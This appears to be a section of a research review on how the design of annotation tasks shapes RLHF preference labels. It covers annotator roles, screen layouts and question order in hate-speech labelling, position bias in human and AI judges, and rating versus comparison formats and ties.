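*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a model's reply to someone who asked which essential oils to use for a kidney infection. The model recommended oregano and clove oil and gave some dosage advice. Suppose 11 annotators judge whether this reply is harmful, and 7 say yes.

If the annotators' role is extension, they should judge the reply by the company's policy, which might allow home remedies as long as the chatbot also tells the user to see a doctor. The designers check the labels against their own reading of the policy. If the designers consider the reply acceptable, they can overrule all seven annotators and either retrain them or stop using them.

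If the developer wants evidence about facts, the annotators should be doctors or pharmacists, and they should judge whether a patient who followed the advice could come to harm. Combining their votes helps if they judge independently. When each is right 70% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 92% of the time, an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. But if the instructions push all 11 towards the same mistake, their combined verdict may be no better than one person's.

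To learn what the community thinks, the developer would recruit a cross-section of the public and record that 64% called the reply harmful, since a majority label would make this reply look the same as one that all 11 had called harmful. Polling the public is a reasonable way to find out whether people would blame a chatbot for recommending clove oil for a kidney infection, but a bad way to find out whether the treatment works.

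If the annotators have authority, they are a randomly chosen panel that decides whether the system should be allowed to give such replies. If the company agreed in advance to majority rule, the seven votes are binding, and the designers have to change the model even if they disagree.

An annotator asked only "is this reply harmful?" doesn't know which of these jobs to do. One may try to guess the company's policy while another gives a personal opinion. Coyne calls the resulting mixture fragmentation and suggests that it partly explains why annotators often disagree. This is a plausible conjecture, and Coyne calls for research on how much instructions change the way annotators approach a question.

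Some roles are also incompatible. A company can't select annotators for agreeing with its designers and then claim that they represent the public. Coyne finds milder conflicts in the 2022 papers. OpenAI screened candidates for agreement with its researchers, which suits extension. But it also asked them for which groups they could recognise sensitive speech, which suits evidence. Coyne also criticises Anthropic for discussing hard cases with workers on Slack, since this would make their judgments less independent. That example is weaker, because Anthropic's account of its data collection describes the channel as a way to ensure fair pay and hear about problems.

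Coyne recommends choosing the annotators' role according to the question and collecting separate labels for each quality. Questions about doses require evidence about facts, while questions about offensiveness require evidence about community opinion. The company can decide the chatbot's tone because it owns the product, but a representative panel is better suited to politically contested questions. This would cost more than a single round of labelling, and someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each quality when they conflict.

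### RLHF as survey research and content moderation

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, read OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards. They argue that RLHF is partly survey research, because it gathers and combines people's judgments, and partly content moderation, because it determines what a chatbot may say. They pay particular attention to how developers select and instruct annotators.

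They find that RLHF, judged as survey research, falls short of established standards on construct validity, population definition, aggregation and interpretation. InstructGPT illustrates these terms. A ranking that puts helpfulness first has poor construct validity as a measure of harmlessness. Defining the population means stating whose views the sample represents, which is hard to do for 40 contractors chosen by a screening test. Aggregation means combining answers, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons had a label from only one contractor. Interpretation means deciding what conclusions the results support. Ouyang and colleagues were careful on this point, writing that they had aligned the model to a specific group and not to "human values" in general.

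A developer that uses annotators only to extend its own judgment, rather than to survey the public, doesn't need a representative sample. It would still have to show that its labels measure what it says they measure, and it would have to stop describing them as the preferences of people in general.

D'Alonzo and colleagues find that content moderation rules are embedded deep in the system, which makes them hard to scrutinise. If a social media company deletes a post, the person who wrote it can at least see that it is gone and look for the rule, but a chatbot's user never sees the responses that training made unlikely.

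They conclude that developers disclose too little about RLHF for people with different values to evaluate the resulting systems. Their review runs to 2026 but covers only OpenAI's public documents, and the company may have internal guidelines that would meet some of these standards. Anthropic's 2026 system card mentions "preference selection", which indicates that people chose between responses, but not what question they answered or how Anthropic defined its terms. Current instructions may be very different from those of 2022, when far fewer people did this work.

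### How much the principles leave undecided

Publishing every instruction would still leave a lot unexplained, because general principles often don't determine which response is better. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) calls the remaining freedom "alignment discretion" and compares it with the discretion of judges. In the paper's example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One annotator cares most about accuracy, another about sending the user to a doctor, and a third about keeping the user calm, so they prefer different responses. The annotators only click on the response they prefer, without recording their reasons, whereas a judge would normally have to explain such a decision.

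To measure this discretion, they used response pairs from two public safety datasets, Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF. They borrowed 21 principles from another project and had GPT-4o decide, for each principle, which response followed it better, if either did. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses. In the rest, all the principles that favoured a response favoured the same one, or none favoured either.

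When the principles agreed, human labels went against them 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these labels arbitrary, which seems too strong, since neither dataset's annotators were working from this list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what the principles implied, as the researchers acknowledge. When they tested other AI models on Anthropic's data, DeepSeek-V3 went against GPT-4o's reading 15.6% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9.3%. Some of the 28.9% is therefore probably due to GPT-4o's interpretation, but people went against it considerably more often than those two models did.

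When principles conflicted in Anthropic's data, annotators tended to side with those against conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and gave less weight to helpfulness, obedience and free speech. This makes sense for a dataset about avoiding harm, though no principle took priority every time. The annotators' choices set these priorities, since Anthropic had largely left the definitions to them.

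Reward models trained on these labels learned much of the same order. Two of them ranked 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the human labels. The language models trained with those reward models differed from the human labels on 71% and 44% of the pairs, and Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to pass human priorities on to a language model. That conclusion is uncertain because they tested each language model by asking it to choose between two responses. The model that differed on 71% of the pairs went against agreed principles about two thirds of the time, both before and after training. Random answers would have done better, so its choices may be a poor guide to what it would write.

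Longer instructions won't remove discretion. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles reduces the number of pairs that no principle covers but creates more conflicts between them. Making the principles more specific reduces the conflicts but leaves more pairs uncovered.

### Tight and loose instructions

The best argument for tight instructions is accountability. If a company writes down what it counts as harmful, critics can quote the rule and dispute it, and the company can't blame its annotators for the result. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company credits experts or the public with decisions it largely made itself. Tight instructions should also lead annotators to treat similar responses alike. OpenAI found with its question about potential harm that people can't answer a vague question without guessing at what it leaves out.

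But annotators may then just repeat the developer's priorities. If they reward hedging because the guidelines tell them to, the developer hasn't learned that anyone likes hedging.

Loose instructions allow annotators to notice things the developer missed. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue that reducing quality to a set of performance thresholds ignores the contextual expertise that socially sensitive judgments require. For example, someone who has left an abusive partner might recognise dangerous relationship advice that would pass a checklist written by engineers. Independent judgment also makes a majority of 11 more reliable than one person. However, annotators left to themselves may still share bad habits, like trusting a link without clicking it. And when only one person labels each pair, the developer can't easily tell whether an unusual judgment reflects an insight or a quirk.

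Developers can avoid part of this dilemma by asking a precise question without dictating the answer. "Would this reply lead someone with a kidney infection to put off seeing a doctor?" is much more specific than "Is this reply harmful?", but the annotator still decides the answer. Sparrow's rules come close to this. A developer that wants annotators to apply its own policy can also add worked examples with the correct answers. One that wants to predict what users will like should probably leave out even a definition of "helpful", because the users won't have read it.

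## Experiments on screen layout and question order

Annotators can answer even a precise question differently depending on where it sits on the screen and what comes before it. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest randomised test of this. Unlike most preference datasets, the experiment had comparable people judge the same items under several designs, though they labelled tweets instead of comparing chatbot replies.

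### Five layouts for the same tweets

The researchers took 3,000 English-language tweets from an existing collection, deliberately including many on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They recruited 917 annotators in the United States through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts. Everyone read the same tutorial, which defined hate speech and offensive language and gave examples. Each annotator judged up to 50 tweets, and three annotators judged each tweet in each layout.

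| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen per tweet: tick hate speech, offensive language, both, or neither | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet: hate speech, then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet: offensive language, then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
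| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators applied both labels least often on the single screen. Kern and colleagues suggest that some people ticked one box and moved on, or that seeing the two categories together made people think too hard about the difference between them. The tutorial may have contributed. It defined offensive language as falling short of hate speech, so someone who had ticked "hate speech" could reasonably have left the other box empty, even though the tutorial also gave an example of a tweet that contained both.

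The experiment can't separate these causes, and Kern and colleagues regret not including a sixth layout with the boxes in reverse order. They suspect most projects use the single screen, because it takes the fewest clicks.

### How much could be chance

Each percentage in the table is based on about 9,000 labels from only about 180 people, so a few unusually strict annotators could shift a percentage. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) estimated from an earlier experiment that differences between annotators explain about 3% of the variation in labels. If the same was true here, the difference between two layouts has a standard error of roughly one percentage point. The largest differences, 6.7 points for hate speech and 7.4 for offensive language, are much too big to be due to chance. Kern and colleagues also report a significant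 effect of question order on hate-speech labels in the two layouts with two screens per tweet, but that difference is only 1.4 points and, on this rough estimate, could be due to chance.

They also took the majority label for each tweet in each layout and measured how well the layouts agreed. On their scale, Krippendorff's alpha, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Pairs of layouts scored between 0.63 and 0.74 for offensive language and between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech. These scores look alarming, but a majority of three people is unstable. Suppose 60% of annotators would call a certain tweet offensive in any layout:

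chance that a group of three has an "offensive" majority: 0.6³ + (3 × 0.6² × 0.4) = 0.648

chance that two such groups disagree: 2 × 0.648 × 0.352 = 0.456

Two groups would therefore reach different verdicts on this tweet 46% of the time even if the layout had no effect. Such cases were common because the researchers chose contentious tweets. To show how much of the disagreement came from the layout, they would have needed a second group of three annotators per tweet using the same layout. The shifts in overall rates are stronger evidence of a layout effect, because random disagreement largely averages out over thousands of labels.

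### Models trained on each layout

Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, an early language model, separately on the labels from each layout, using 2,250 tweets for training and the other 750 for testing. They repeated the training ten times per layout and averaged the results. They mainly measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on tweets labelled "yes" and its accuracy on tweets labelled "no", so guessing would score about 50%.

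When tested on labels from all five layouts together, the models scored between 77.2% and 80.2% for offensive language and between 68.1% and 70.4% for hate speech. The model trained on single-screen labels scored lowest for offensive language. No model had an advantage on test labels from its own layout, which suggests that the layouts did not teach the models distinct ideas of offensiveness. Scores also depended on which layout the test labels came from, so a developer who tests a model on labels from only one layout may get a misleading score.

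The models' predictions give better evidence that the layout affected what they learned. For offensive language, the four models trained on the other layouts agreed closely (alpha between 0.86 and 0.90), but the single-screen model agreed with them less (0.68 to 0.75). Random error should have affected all five models about equally. For hate speech, the models agreed with one another much more than the majority labels had, which suggests that much of the disagreement in those labels was noise that the models did not learn.

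Kern and colleagues suggest mixing several layouts within a dataset until researchers know which is best. If each tweet has a correct label, the layouts introduced errors, but if the different sets of labels are equally valid, changing the layout changed the concept being measured. Which interpretation is right depends on whether annotators bring already formed views to the task or work out an answer from more basic values.

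### Earlier questions and earlier tweets

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of question order. In *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), 1,007 annotators labelled 20 tweets. One group picked one category from a list. A second group answered the hate-speech question first and saw the offensive-language question only if they said no. A third group answered the offensive-language question first and saw the hate-speech question only if they said yes.

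Kern and colleagues report that annotators called 41.3% of tweets hateful when they picked from the list, 46.6% when the hate-speech question came first, and 39.3% when it came second. But changing the order also changed which answer let annotators skip the second question. When the hate-speech question came first, they could skip the second by answering yes, and more of them did. When the offensive-language question came first, they could skip the second by answering no, and about 27% of labels were neither hateful nor offensive, compared with about 19% when annotators picked from the list. Some versions also offered "don't know", which may account for part of these figures. Both changes are what you would expect if some annotators chose whichever answer let them skip a question, a habit that survey researchers have documented.

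The same experiment varied which tweets came first. Annotators called a set of middling tweets hateful 51% of the time after milder tweets, but 33% after worse ones. This is a contrast effect, in which people judge an item against those they have just seen. The 18-point difference is much larger than any difference between the five layouts, but it comes from a small set of tweets, and Eckman and colleagues describe it only as "some evidence".

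Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found links between consecutive labels in three other crowdsourced datasets (*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*). A poor item could raise or lower the next item's score, so a developer can't correct for the effect by always adjusting scores in the same direction.

A 2024 study by Beck and colleagues, summarised in Beck's *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), found that annotators became slightly less likely to call tweets hateful or offensive as the session went on, perhaps from fatigue or practice. The study reanalysed the labels from the five-layout experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation that annotation design matters. Beck recommends showing items in random order. This conflicts with active learning, which selects the next items for people to label by how much they are expected to improve the model.

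### AI annotators under twelve designs

AI models don't get bored or look for the answer with the fewest clicks, so using them as annotators might avoid these problems. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the same 3,000 tweets to seven models. It asked about offensive language and hate speech separately or together, in either order. It also varied whether the model saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each of the 12 resulting designs.

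When a model repeated the same design, its labels agreed very well, with a median kappa of 0.91 (kappa is another measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Across designs, the median fell to 0.76, calculated with a slightly different version of kappa. Random variation is unlikely to explain the drop, because the comparison across designs used each model's majority answer from three runs. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design.

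Reiter and colleagues compared this sensitivity with that of the human annotators in the five-layout experiment. The standard deviation of the label rate across designs was 5.6–5.7 percentage points for the AI models and 2.7–3.3 for people. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because none of the human layouts asked for confidence. Without the designs that asked for it, the models' figures were 4.6 points for offensive language and 5.1 for hate speech, or 1.4 and 1.9 times the human figures. The remaining designs still differed, because only the models saw tweets in batches of six.

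The models also varied widely around this average. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model that often gave inconsistent labels even within one design, and the share of tweets it labelled offensive fell by 20 percentage points when it received them in batches. The same change made almost no difference for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was the most consistent of the seven models across designs, but its label still changed between designs for 14–15% of tweets. The study did not include Claude or Gemini models.

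The researchers use the term "instrument uncertainty" for the variation that comes from the choice of model and task design. Their estimate of the share of tweets that are offensive has a margin of plus or minus 1.5 points if they count only the error from sampling 3,000 tweets. The margin rises to 12.8 points when they also include variation from repeated runs, task design and choice of model. For hate speech, the equivalent margin is 17.7 points. Labelling more tweets would reduce only the sampling error.

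Replacing human annotators with an AI judge doesn't remove the effects of task design, because the design of the prompt also affects the judge's answers. It may make these effects harder to notice, because a judge that gives the same answer every time looks trustworthy.

Testing a design on people also won't show how a model will respond to it. Asking both questions together lowered people's offensive-language labels by 6.0 points but raised the models' by 2.7. The response format may explain part of this difference, since people could leave a box unticked but the models had to answer each question explicitly.

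Reiter and colleagues also doubt that a model's stated confidence can replace a comparison of designs. Asking for confidence changed the labels, and showing tweets in batches lowered the stated confidence. However, their figures suggest that stated confidence has some use. Given one tweet whose label later changed and one whose label did not, GPT-5.4 reported lower confidence for the first about 93% of the time. A developer could use this to decide which items to recheck, but not which design's label to keep.

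### From labelling tweets to comparing responses

Annotators need a cut-off to label a tweet as hateful, and the layouts may mostly have changed where they put it. They don't need a cut-off to compare two responses, so if a screen makes them stricter about harm, they will judge both responses more strictly and may still prefer the same one. A seven-point shift in tweet labels is therefore no reason to expect an equal shift in preference labels.

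This protection works only when the design affects both responses equally. For example, a narrow text column that makes long answers tiring to read puts the longer response at a disadvantage, even when the annotator treats both fairly. Reiter and colleagues make the same point about comparing groups or periods labelled with a single instrument.

The tweet experiments apply more directly when annotators judge each response by itself, as DeepMind's did when they decided whether Sparrow had broken a rule and OpenAI's did when they recorded whether a response denigrated a protected class. If a developer puts ten such questions on one screen with tick boxes, the design closely resembles the single-screen layout. There is also reason to expect preference labels in general to be sensitive to the wording and order of questions, since survey research cited by Kern and colleagues finds that these affect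 opinions more than reports of fact.

Few published experiments randomise response position, pair order or display format while human annotators compare AI responses. Outside researchers can seldom fill this gap by reanalysing developers' data. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with fully open human preference data.

### Which response comes first

NVIDIA's dataset does allow a partial check. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators compare the two responses in most tasks. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They may have favoured the response they read last, but the researchers point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The annotators' separate helpfulness scores showed a similar gap, which fits either explanation. Showing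 each pair in reverse order to half its annotators would have distinguished the two explanations.

Even if position caused the whole difference, the effect would be small. Excluding ties, the second response won 53% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(41.6/36.5) = 0.13, compared with 0.41 for the 60% preference in the first section's example. If one model's responses always came second, the reward model would learn their positional advantage as if it were quality. Randomising the order would prevent this, because the preference for the second response would then favour neither model and would act like random error.

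In August 2009 the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange stopped listing answers with equal scores from oldest to newest and began listing them in random order, which created a natural experiment with human-written answers. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) reports that an older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it was listed first than when positions were random. The preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers on the page. This suggests that ranking many responses at once, as InstructGPT's annotators did with up to nine, could be more prone to order bias than comparing two. But website visitors can stop reading once they find a good answer, whereas paid annotators are supposed to read them all.

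Researchers have tested AI judges far more often, because swapping two responses and asking again costs almost nothing. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), an AI judge agreed with human labels 63.0% of the time when the response people had chosen came first, and 69.3% when it came second. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini instead favored the first response, which won on 21 of 29 questions. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses 27 runs in which AI models, some of them several years old, chose between two texts. Order alone determined the choice on 8% to 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%.

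Newer models can show less position bias. GPT-5.4 was the only one of eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns replies containing advertisements, without a clear lean towards one position in either condition. Position also matters less when one response is plainly better. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4's position bias almost disappeared when the two models it was comparing differed greatly in quality. A developer who checks a judge only on pairs with a clear winner could therefore miss the bias.

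### Plain text or a list of claims

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a display format with 160 people recruited online. The usual screen shows the two responses as blocks of text. The new format breaks each response into short claims, fades those that an algorithm rates as less relevant to the prompt, and links similar claims across the two responses. If both responses recommend a practice run, for example, a reader can see this without searching through two paragraphs.

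People using the new screen agreed with the reference labels 4.7 percentage points more often and took 18 seconds longer on average. When people were unsure of their answer, the increase in agreement was 6.4 points. This shows that the display can change preference labels for AI responses, but whether the labels became better depends on how good the reference labels were. Shi and colleagues took the reference labels from Anthropic's published preference data, whose annotators had compared ordinary text and had often disagreed with Anthropic's own researchers.

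The new screen also changed several things at once. A follow-up with 36 people suggested that ordering the claims by relevance helped them focus and that the links made comparison easier. The relevance ratings could introduce bias, because an algorithm decides which claims to fade before the annotator has judged anything.

Shi and colleagues say their design suits factual and practical comparisons but not overall judgments of tone, style or coherence. For the panicking presenter, a list of claims would make it easy to compare the advice on practice and sleep, but it would be a poor way to judge a reply's warmth, which depends partly on how the sentences sound together.

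## Experiments on ratings, side-by-side comparisons and ties

Annotators can only give the answers the task allows. If the only buttons are "A is better" and "B is better", an annotator who thinks both replies to the panicking presenter are equally good can't record that.

### What each format records

| Response format | What the annotator records | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, such as 1 to 7 | How good one response is | Which of two responses with equal scores is better |
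| Choice between two | Which response is better | By how much, and whether either is any good |
| Graded choice, such as "slightly better" | Which is better and roughly by how much | Whether either is any good |
| Ranking of several | An order for all of them | How far apart they are |
| Tie | No preference | Whether both are good or both are poor |
| "Both bad" | Neither is acceptable | Which is less bad |
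| "Cannot judge" | The annotator is unable to answer | Anything about the responses |

Developers often convert one format into another. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and two ratings yield a preference for whichever response scored higher. Converting ratings this way assumes that people would have chosen the response they rated higher, but the casino gamblers often chose the bet they had valued less.

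### Equal ratings beside a firm choice

In this made-up example, an annotator thinks the warm reply to the presenter is somewhat better than the blunt one. The top row shows their opinion on a finer scale than the task offers.

| | A (warm) | B (blunt) |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion on a finer scale | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Rating in whole numbers | 5 | 5 |
| Side-by-side choice | Chosen | Not chosen |

An annotator can rate two replies 5 and still prefer one of them without making a mistake. Both opinions round to 5, but the difference may be obvious when the replies are side by side. A developer who had only the ratings would record a tie.

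NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 annotators scored each of two responses from 1 to 5 and then chose between them. When the helpfulness scores were equal, the combined choices favoured one response 45.5% of the time, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that choosing reveals finer distinctions than scoring. Some of these preferences could be due to chance, because annotators could not record a tie and the researchers kept only the three most similar answers out of three to five. If everyone had picked one of the two "slightly better" options at random, three annotators would have produced a winner 25% of the time, four 62.5% of the time, and five every time, since at least three must agree.

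### Ratings and rankings in 2023

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was an early test of whether ratings and side-by-side comparisons agree. It used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Thirteen crowd workers rated responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers combined three workers' answers on each item and counted equal ratings as a tie.

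The paper's introduction gives the rate of disagreement between human ratings and rankings as 58%. The detailed results give 59.4% for people and 58% for GPT-3.5, so the introduction seems to have swapped the two figures. The human results break down as follows:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% |
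| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

In most of the disagreements, therefore, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, as in the example of the two 5s. Only one pair in seven had opposite winners, but that is still about a third of the pairs for which both formats produced a winner.

Even unrelated answers would sometimes match. Multiplying the share of ties, wins for response 1 and wins for response 2 in each format gives the agreement to expect by chance:

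(0.408 × 0.309) + (0.291 × 0.320) + (0.300 × 0.371) = 0.33

The actual agreement was 40.6%, not much better. But different people used each format, and people often disagreed even when they used the same one. When a fourth worker compared the same pairs, their choices matched the combined answer of the other three only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one of the two answers was "equal". Bansal and colleagues did not test how often two separate groups would disagree if both gave ratings, so it is unknown how much of the 59.4% disagreement comes from the format.

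Another of their checks suggests that the format matters less. They collected another set of ratings from 1 to 7 while showing annotators both responses, and these disagreed with the original ratings on 58% of pairs. Either seeing the other response affects judgments about as much as switching from scores to choices, or most of the disagreement is noise.

They also trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, using labels from GPT-3.5 because they had too few human labels. Alpaca then wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new prompts, and the researchers kept the response that each reward model scored highest. Human judges compared or rated the chosen responses against answers from an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate.

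| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side choices | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Separate ratings | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

In each evaluation format, the system trained on that format had the higher win rate, by 0.7 points under ratings and 5.9 points under comparisons. A win rate based on 553 prompts has a standard error of about two points, so the difference under ratings could easily be chance, while the difference under comparisons is harder to dismiss. A developer who trains and tests with comparisons may see an improvement that would look much smaller in ratings.

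### The same experts using both formats

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested both formats on the same 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres. Each specialist rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on several qualities, rested for two days, and then compared 612 pairs of the same paintings, with ties allowed.

All five experts gave the same answer on 42.4% of comparisons. When the researchers used the ratings to work out a winner or a tie for the same pairs, all five agreed on only 28.7%. Practice may explain some of the difference, because the experts always did the comparisons after the ratings.

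Each expert saw 30 of the pairs again later, and their rate of giving the same answer ranged from 78.3% to 93.3%. Zhao and colleagues report these rates only for comparisons, so they don't show which format is more repeatable.

Their results do show why ratings from different people are hard to combine. Experts could look at reference paintings for each score whenever they liked, yet their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Comparisons don't require a shared scale, but people can still differ in how often they call ties. Some experts never called one, while another did so on 25.7% of comparisons.

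Rating took about 7 hours in total and comparing took 108, mainly because each expert judged 612 pairs and only 50 paintings. The typical expert spent 21 to 28 seconds comparing a pair and 12 to 46 seconds rating a painting. A developer with two responses per prompt needs either two ratings or one comparison, so comparing could well take less time. Ratings save time when there are many responses, since nine ratings can replace 36 comparisons.

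### The same words read and heard

People may also judge a response differently when they hear it than when they read it. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) randomly assigned people to read or listen to the same chatbot responses to 100 prompts. The 94 people in the analysis scored each response on a slider from 1 to 100, with the numbers hidden, and then chose A, B or a tie. About nine people judged each response in each medium.

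Readers and listeners gave the higher average score to the same response on 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. There was no second group of readers, so it is unclear how often two groups would disagree even in the same medium. However, in a separate statistical test, the medium's effect on preferences varied between prompts more than chance would explain. The higher-scoring response differed between readers and listeners on 68% of the prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation, and on 35% of the others.

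Listeners also picked a winner on smaller score differences. When people chose A or B, the median gap between their two scores was 34 points for readers and 20 for listeners. Treating every gap below 20 points as a tie would erase nearly half of the listeners' stated preferences. The neutral synthetic voice seems to account for part of the difference between the groups, because a more expressive voice brought listeners closer to readers. Both groups gave longer responses higher scores, but the effect was weaker for listeners, who can't skim or see how long a response is.

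Both groups scored a response higher when it came second. Broukhim and colleagues balanced the order of the responses, so this is better evidence of a position effect than the tendency to prefer the second response in HelpSteer2. However, their participants received the responses one after the other, and the effect may be smaller when both are on screen together.

The study also shows how little a single score reveals. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, one reader's score had a reliability of 0.241. The standard formula for averaging k people's scores gives

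reliability = (k × 0.241) / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.241)

which is about 0.56 for four people and 0.74 for nine. Most InstructGPT comparisons had a label from one person. These figures describe slider scores and not choices, but they are a reason to be cautious about any single label.

### What a tie can mean

Ties are common when people can record them. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that roughly 30–40% of votes were draws in three public datasets from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of only 11.4% across pairs of models with many votes. The figures may differ partly because some counts include votes that both answers were bad.

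Tang and colleagues found that ties were 37% more likely on very easy prompts and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, but hardly more likely between models with similar ratings. Model rankings usually treat a tie as a sign that two models are equally capable, but if both answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, the tie shows only that the question was easy. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, however, found more ties between close rivals, with a median tie rate of 21.1% when the other votes split almost evenly. The results may differ because that paper measured closeness from votes between the two models being compared, whereas Tang and colleagues used overall ratings.

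A tie option also separates indifference from disagreement. If 100 people must choose and split evenly, they may all be indifferent, or two groups of 50 may hold strong opposing views. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) includes a "no preference" option for this reason, contrary to the international standard for such tests.

### How a forced choice turns indifference into a label

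Wang and colleagues gave HelpSteer2 annotators no tie option, to discourage them from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for small differences. This is sensible if there is a difference to find. But if an annotator looks carefully and still has no preference, the forced answer is what survey researchers call a non-attitude, an answer from someone with no opinion on the question. *Automatic Audio Equalization with Semantic Embeddings* (2026) describes a listening test that encouraged unsure participants to choose at random. In the stored data, those choices look the same as real preferences.

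Suppose 36 of 100 annotators prefer A, 24 prefer B, and 40 have no preference. The last column uses the reward formula from the first section.

| What the 40 do | A's share of the choices | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Record a tie, which the developer drops | 60% | +0.41 |
| Choose at random | 56% | +0.24 |
| All choose B because it is longer | 36% | −0.58 |

A shared habit can reverse the gap, whereas random choices only shrink it. B comes out ahead if more than 26 of the 40 choose it. The HelpSteer2 labels may reflect such a habit, since 3.7 points of their 5.1-point lean towards the second response came from "slightly better" labels. That would make sense if position mainly swayed annotators who were nearly indifferent, though the lean may have another cause.

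Offering ties creates a problem for the analysis. Simulations in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) counted each tie as half a vote for either side. Results became more precise but understated real differences, because some people press "no preference" when they see only a small difference. A statistical model can instead give ties their own probability. Zhao and colleagues used one from 1970 by the statistician Roger Davidson:

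P(tie) = ν / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν)

Here d is the gap between the two scores, and ν describes how readily people call a tie. When ν is 1, the chance of a tie is 33% for equal scores, 24% for a gap of 2, and 12% for a gap of 4, so a tie counts as evidence that the scores are close.

Training methods can also try to detect ties that nobody recorded. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes one that was more robust than a rival method when the researchers replaced 30% of the training pairs with equally scored responses. On a separate dataset of human labels, however, its average estimated chance of a tie was only slightly higher for pairs that most annotators had called ties (10.0%) than for pairs with unanimous annotators (8.1%), so asking annotators to record ties is likely to work better than estimating them afterwards.

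"Both bad" and "cannot judge" need separate buttons. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) told annotators not to force a preference but combined these two answers in one option. An annotator who knows that both solutions are wrong would therefore give the same label as one who can't follow the mathematics.

Developers must also decide what to do when an annotator rejects both responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) discarded a pair if any of its three to five annotators chose "Neither response is valid". This rule removes unusable items, but it also loses evidence that both models may have failed on the prompt. Graded choices raise a separate problem, because the same label may not mean the same thing to different annotators. In the same dataset, one vendor's annotators tended to choose "better", while another's more often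 chose "slightly better". The vendors may have trained their annotators differently, or the second vendor's prompts may have been easier.

### When to compare, rate or do both

Comparisons suit a developer who only needs to know which response is better. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, argue that comparisons are usually more sensitive and less noisy than ratings, because different people interpret a numerical scale differently. But if two replies about a kidney infection are both dangerous, a forced comparison still makes the annotator pick one as better, while ratings can show that neither is fit to send.

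Collecting both scores and preferences takes longer and can change the answers. For *SAM Audio* (2025), annotators scored two audio extracts side by side and always stated a preference as well. They agreed with one another more than annotators who gave only scores or only preferences, but each item took about two minutes, compared with one minute for a preference alone. An extract also got lower scores when it appeared beside a better one, so anyone who needs absolute scores should collect them before showing the alternative. The researchers asked for a preference every time because they suspected that annotators would avoid equal scores if a tie led to an extra question, but they didn't test this.

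The benefit for training looks small. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer2 model scored 93.0 when trained on helpfulness ratings and 92.7 when trained on choices weighted by strength. Ignoring strength lowered the score to 91.5, and training on ratings and then choices raised it to 93.7. The same team later stopped using RewardBench, partly because the best models already scored above 95%.

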